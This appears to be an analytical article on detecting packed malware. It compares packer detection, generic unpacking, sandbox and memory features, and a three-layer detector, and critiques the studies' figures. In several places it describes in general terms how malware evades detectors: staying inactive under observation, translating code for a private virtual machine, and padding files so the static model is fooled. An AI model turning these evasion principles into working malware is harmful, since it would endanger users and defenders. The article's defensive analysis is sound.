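Packing was 1.07 times as common among malicious files as among benign ones in the downloads that Rahbarinia and colleagues studied (58% against 54%), and about 1.5 times as common in the vendor's files that Aghakhani and colleagues describe (75% against up to 50%). If 1% of all files are malicious, finding that a file is packed raises the probability that it is malicious to between 1.1% and 1.5%, which is far too low to justify blocking it. Detecting packing is useful for deciding which files need unpacking or a closer look.

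### What unpackers assume

An unpacker written for one packer reverses that packer's steps. UPX, for example, comes with its own decompressor. A generic unpacker doesn't know which packer was used, so it usually runs the file and monitors memory. The usual clue to unpacking, described by Bertrand Van Ouytsel, Legay and colleagues in *Assessing static and dynamic features for packing detection*, is that a program writes data to memory and then executes it as code. When the routine in the packed file has restored the original program, it jumps to that program's first instruction. The unpacker can then save the contents of memory for static analysis.

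This method assumes that the file runs normally under observation, that the whole program is in memory at some moment, and that the unpacker can recognise that moment. It also assumes that the restored program consists of ordinary machine instructions.

Complex packers break these assumptions. A packer with several layers executes newly written memory several times, and the code that appears after the first layer may be only another unpacking routine. The most complex packers restore one fragment of code at a time, so no single snapshot contains the whole program. Packers that translate code into a private format for a virtual machine never restore the original instructions. Analysts then have to translate the private format back, which Alkhateeb and colleagues say takes a lot of computing power and memory, and often long automated runs and manual work.

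A monitor that watches for unpacking can also be wrong about programs that were never packed. Some legitimate programs load a library into memory by hand and then run it, which the monitor cannot distinguish from unpacking. An unpacker may also stop too early or save a damaged file. Li and colleagues found failed outputs of this kind that still contained the unpacking routine but no packed data. These files misled signature tools, which look for that routine.

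Unpacking matters most for methods that analyse instructions in detail. Bertrand Van Ouytsel and colleagues use symbolic execution, which explores a program's possible paths using unknown values instead of real inputs. Their tool mapped all the behaviour of a small test program in a few seconds. After they packed the program with UPX, the tool recorded no calls to Windows functions within 15 minutes because it was still analysing the code that unpacks the program.

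### A matched test of unpacking

The most direct measurement of what unpacking recovers is a September 2026 test in *Delphi Scanner*, which scanned 106 malicious files both packed with UPX and unpacked with UPX's own decompressor. The detector is a neural network that reads only each file's list of imported functions.

| Version of the malware | Recall |
|---|---|
| Packed with UPX | 92.08% |
| Unpacked | 97.16% |

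Unpacking therefore helped the detector catch only about five more files out of 106. The detection rate for packed files does not correspond to a whole number out of 106, but it would fit 93 out of 101. The detector may therefore have failed to process the other five files, though the paper does not mention this.

The test covers the easiest case, because UPX is a simple packer and its own decompressor had to work on every file in the sample. It does not show what a generic unpacker would recover from files packed with Themida or a custom packer.

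The test also contains no benign files, which makes the 92.08% hard to interpret. UPX hides most imports, so the network received very little information about the original program. It may have caught the packed malware because it had learned to associate UPX's short import list with malware. A detector that flagged every UPX file would have scored 100% on the packed half of this test. In the earlier experiment by Fleshman and colleagues, packing with UPX mainly raised false alarms on benign software, which a test on malware alone cannot measure. Packed and unpacked copies of legitimate programs would have shown whether unpacking also reduces false alarms.

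### Adding features from running the program

Dynamic analysis does not require recovering the original code, because a packed program has to restore itself before it can do anything. In *MLxPack*, Sun, Abuhamad and colleagues (2022) measured how much this helps on 107,599 Windows programs, including 70,062 packed with ten different packers. They extracted 36 static features, mostly describing control flow structure and use of common libraries, and 14 features from sandbox reports, including the number of function calls, libraries loaded and network connections. They trained seven kinds of classifier on each feature set and on both together.

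On packed files, most classifiers scored about 73% to 76% with static features alone. A random forest reached an F1 score of about 85% with sandbox features alone and about 90% with both sets. The researchers reported a gain of 2% to 3% from combining the two sets, but that is the gain over sandbox features alone. The gain over static features alone was about 15 points.

That larger gain probably reflects the choice of the 36 static features more than the limits of static analysis. The study reused the files of Aghakhani and colleagues, whose own random forest had classified about 88% of packed files correctly with a far larger set of static features. This is close to the 90% that the smaller set reached with a sandbox's help. Some of the 14 "dynamic" features are also static, such as the counts of a program's imports and resources, which the sandbox reads from the file without running it.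 The resource count was one of the most important features in the combined models.

The study's "unpacked" group is also doubtful. Sun and colleagues list 25,065 unpacked malicious files, but Aghakhani and colleagues had removed all apparently unpacked malware from their collection. The label probably means only that nobody had repacked these files in the laboratory. If so, the drop in performance from "unpacked" to "packed" files is partly a drop from malware packed once to malware packed twice.

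The paper gives precision and recall but no false positive rate. If both are 90%, the forest flagged about 10% of packed benign files in a balanced test set, or about 21% if the test set kept the original two-to-one ratio of malware to benign files. Either rate is far too high for an antivirus product.

### Static and dynamic signs of packing

Bertrand Van Ouytsel and colleagues made a similar comparison, but for detecting whether a file is packed. They trained tree-based models on 119 static features, 107 dynamic features, or both. The dynamic features included changes in a program's entropy while it ran, the first bytes it executed and the functions it called.

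All the models were nearly perfect on 2,198 harmless programs, most of them packed with a known tool, but they missed a large share of the packed files among 5,728 collected in the wild. Observing the programs as they ran did not solve the problem of unfamiliar packers.

New models trained on the wild files showed a clearer difference between the feature sets. The results are for a random forest. The last column is calculated from the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of packed files and the share of unpacked files that a model classifies correctly.

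| Features | Packed files detected | Balanced accuracy | Unpacked files wrongly called packed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 98% | 0.77 | 44% |
| Dynamic | 98% | 0.86 | 26% |
| Both | 98% | 0.91 | 16% |

The dynamic features helped mainly by reducing false alarms. Part of this advantage may come from the labels, because Aghakhani and colleagues had labelled these files partly by watching for unpacking in a sandbox, and the dynamic features measure related events.

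### Features from memory

A snapshot of a computer's memory can also contain what a program has unpacked. Sharmila, Tiwari and Chaudhari (2024), in *Obfuscated Memory Malware Detection*, trained a random forest on features from such snapshots. It separated malware from benign activity with 99.98% accuracy and sorted records into benign activity, spyware, ransomware and trojans with 89.07% accuracy.

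The first result is weak evidence that memory features defeat obfuscation. Naive Bayes, one of the simplest classifiers, scored 99.21% on the same data, so the task was easy. Half of the dataset's 58,596 records are malicious, but its description lists only 2,916 malicious samples, which suggests about ten records per malicious program. Sharmila and colleagues set aside 20% of the data for testing and do not mention keeping records of the same program together, so a random split would have put nearly every malicious program in both the training and test sets.

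### The cost of running every file

The most obvious drawback of running files is the time it takes. Ponte and colleagues measured about 0.26 seconds per file to extract static features, against about 8.1 seconds to run a file in an emulator, which is software that imitates Windows. At VirusTotal's volume of 680,000 new files a day, extracting static features would take about two machines, each processing one file at a time, while emulation would take about 64. A fuller sandbox run takes longer. Bertrand Van Ouytsel and colleagues cite a finding that malware shows most of its malicious activity within two minutes, and running every file for that long would take more than 900 machines. Their own study left out two kinds of memory monitoring that slowed the analysis too much.

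About a fifth of the files in Ponte and colleagues' training data had no successful emulation report. Of the 78,084 successful reports, more than 10,000 duplicated others, partly because of limits in the emulator. Even a successful run follows only one path through the program, so it may miss actions that depend on a date, a command from a server or a particular victim.

Malware can also behave differently when it detects that it is being observed, so a run that shows nothing malicious does not prove that a file is harmless. Behaviour may still be more stable than file contents. In the study by Dambra and colleagues, dynamic features generalised better than static ones to malware families absent from the training data.

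### A detector with three layers

Commercial products limit this overhead by running lightweight methods first. In September 2026, Ponte and colleagues published a study measuring the trade-offs of this design with their three-layer system, OBELISK. Its signature layer has 236 rules and a list of known Windows files, and its behavioural layer is a neural network that reads emulator reports.

The static model between them gives each file a probability $p$ of being malicious. In the faster versions of the system, a threshold $\delta$ decides what happens next:

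$$p \le \delta: \text{ benign} \qquad p \ge 1-\delta: \text{ malicious} \qquad \text{otherwise: run the emulator}$$

With $\delta$ at 0.037, the highest value tested, the emulator receives only files with a probability between 3.7% and 96.3%. The standard version has a single threshold and emulates every file that the earlier layers have not flagged or recognised, so nearly all legitimate software goes through emulation, the slowest layer. It averages at least four seconds per file, about ten times as long as most of the faster versions.

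The faster versions lost little accuracy in ordinary use. One of them trained its behavioural network on 3,373 reports instead of 67,611, which cut the emulation time for training from about 150 hours to less than 8. At $\delta = 0.037$ it caught about 96% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. Sending more files to the emulator lowered detection, because the behavioural network was less accurate than the static model.

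The ranking changed when the researchers attacked the system with malware containing added content, and the standard version became the most robust in almost every setting. In the fastest version, an attack could succeed by fooling the static model alone, and the behavioural network, trained on so few reports, stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. An intermediate threshold of about 0.003 kept the average loss in detection, relative to the standard version, below 10%.

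Signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks on the standard version when the attacker did not know the rules, but only about 25% when the attacker did. Attacks also slowed the system, because the altered files were larger and more of them reached the emulator.

These results are probably optimistic for three reasons. The researchers attacked only the signatures and the static model, not the behavioural network. They excluded test files that the system could not process, whereas a real product must classify those too. About half of the benign test files came from 2024 and all the malware from 2022, so differences in age may have made the two classes easier to separate. The researchers also did not control for packing or count the packed files in the collection, so the 96% cannot be read as a detection rate for packed malware.

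### What each method still misses

The table shows how the four approaches would handle a legitimate program and variants of the imaginary password thief. The entries are based on how the methods work, not on a single experiment.

| File | Packer detection | Unpacking | Running the file | Layered system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief packed with UPX | Finds packing, not malice | Recovers the program | Usually reveals the theft | Usually catches it |
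| Thief translated for a private virtual machine | Finds packing, not malice | Does not recover the original code | Can reveal the theft | Depends on the emulator layer |
| Packed thief that stays inactive under observation | Finds packing, not malice | May never see the program restored | Records nothing harmful | Has only static evidence |
| Unpacked thief with added benign content | Finds nothing | Has nothing to recover | Can reveal the theft | Misses it if the static model is confident |
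| Legitimate packed program | Same result as for packed malware | Recovers the program if the packer is simple | Usually records harmless behaviour | Raises a false alarm if the static model is confident |

Generic unpacking and dynamic analysis both depend on the program running normally, so malware that stays inactive can evade both. Using the two together therefore helps less than their separate detection rates suggest. Static packer detection does not have this weakness, but it cannot distinguish packed malware from packed legitimate programs.

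A vendor could block every packed file that it fails to unpack or run. Suppose that a tenth of legitimate files are packed and that the emulator fails on a fifth of those, as it did on the training files for OBELISK. The rule would block 2% of all legitimate files, 20 times the antivirus industry's usual limit of 0.1%. Exempting known programs and trusted publishers would lower that figure, but the rule would still affect small developers who pack their software.
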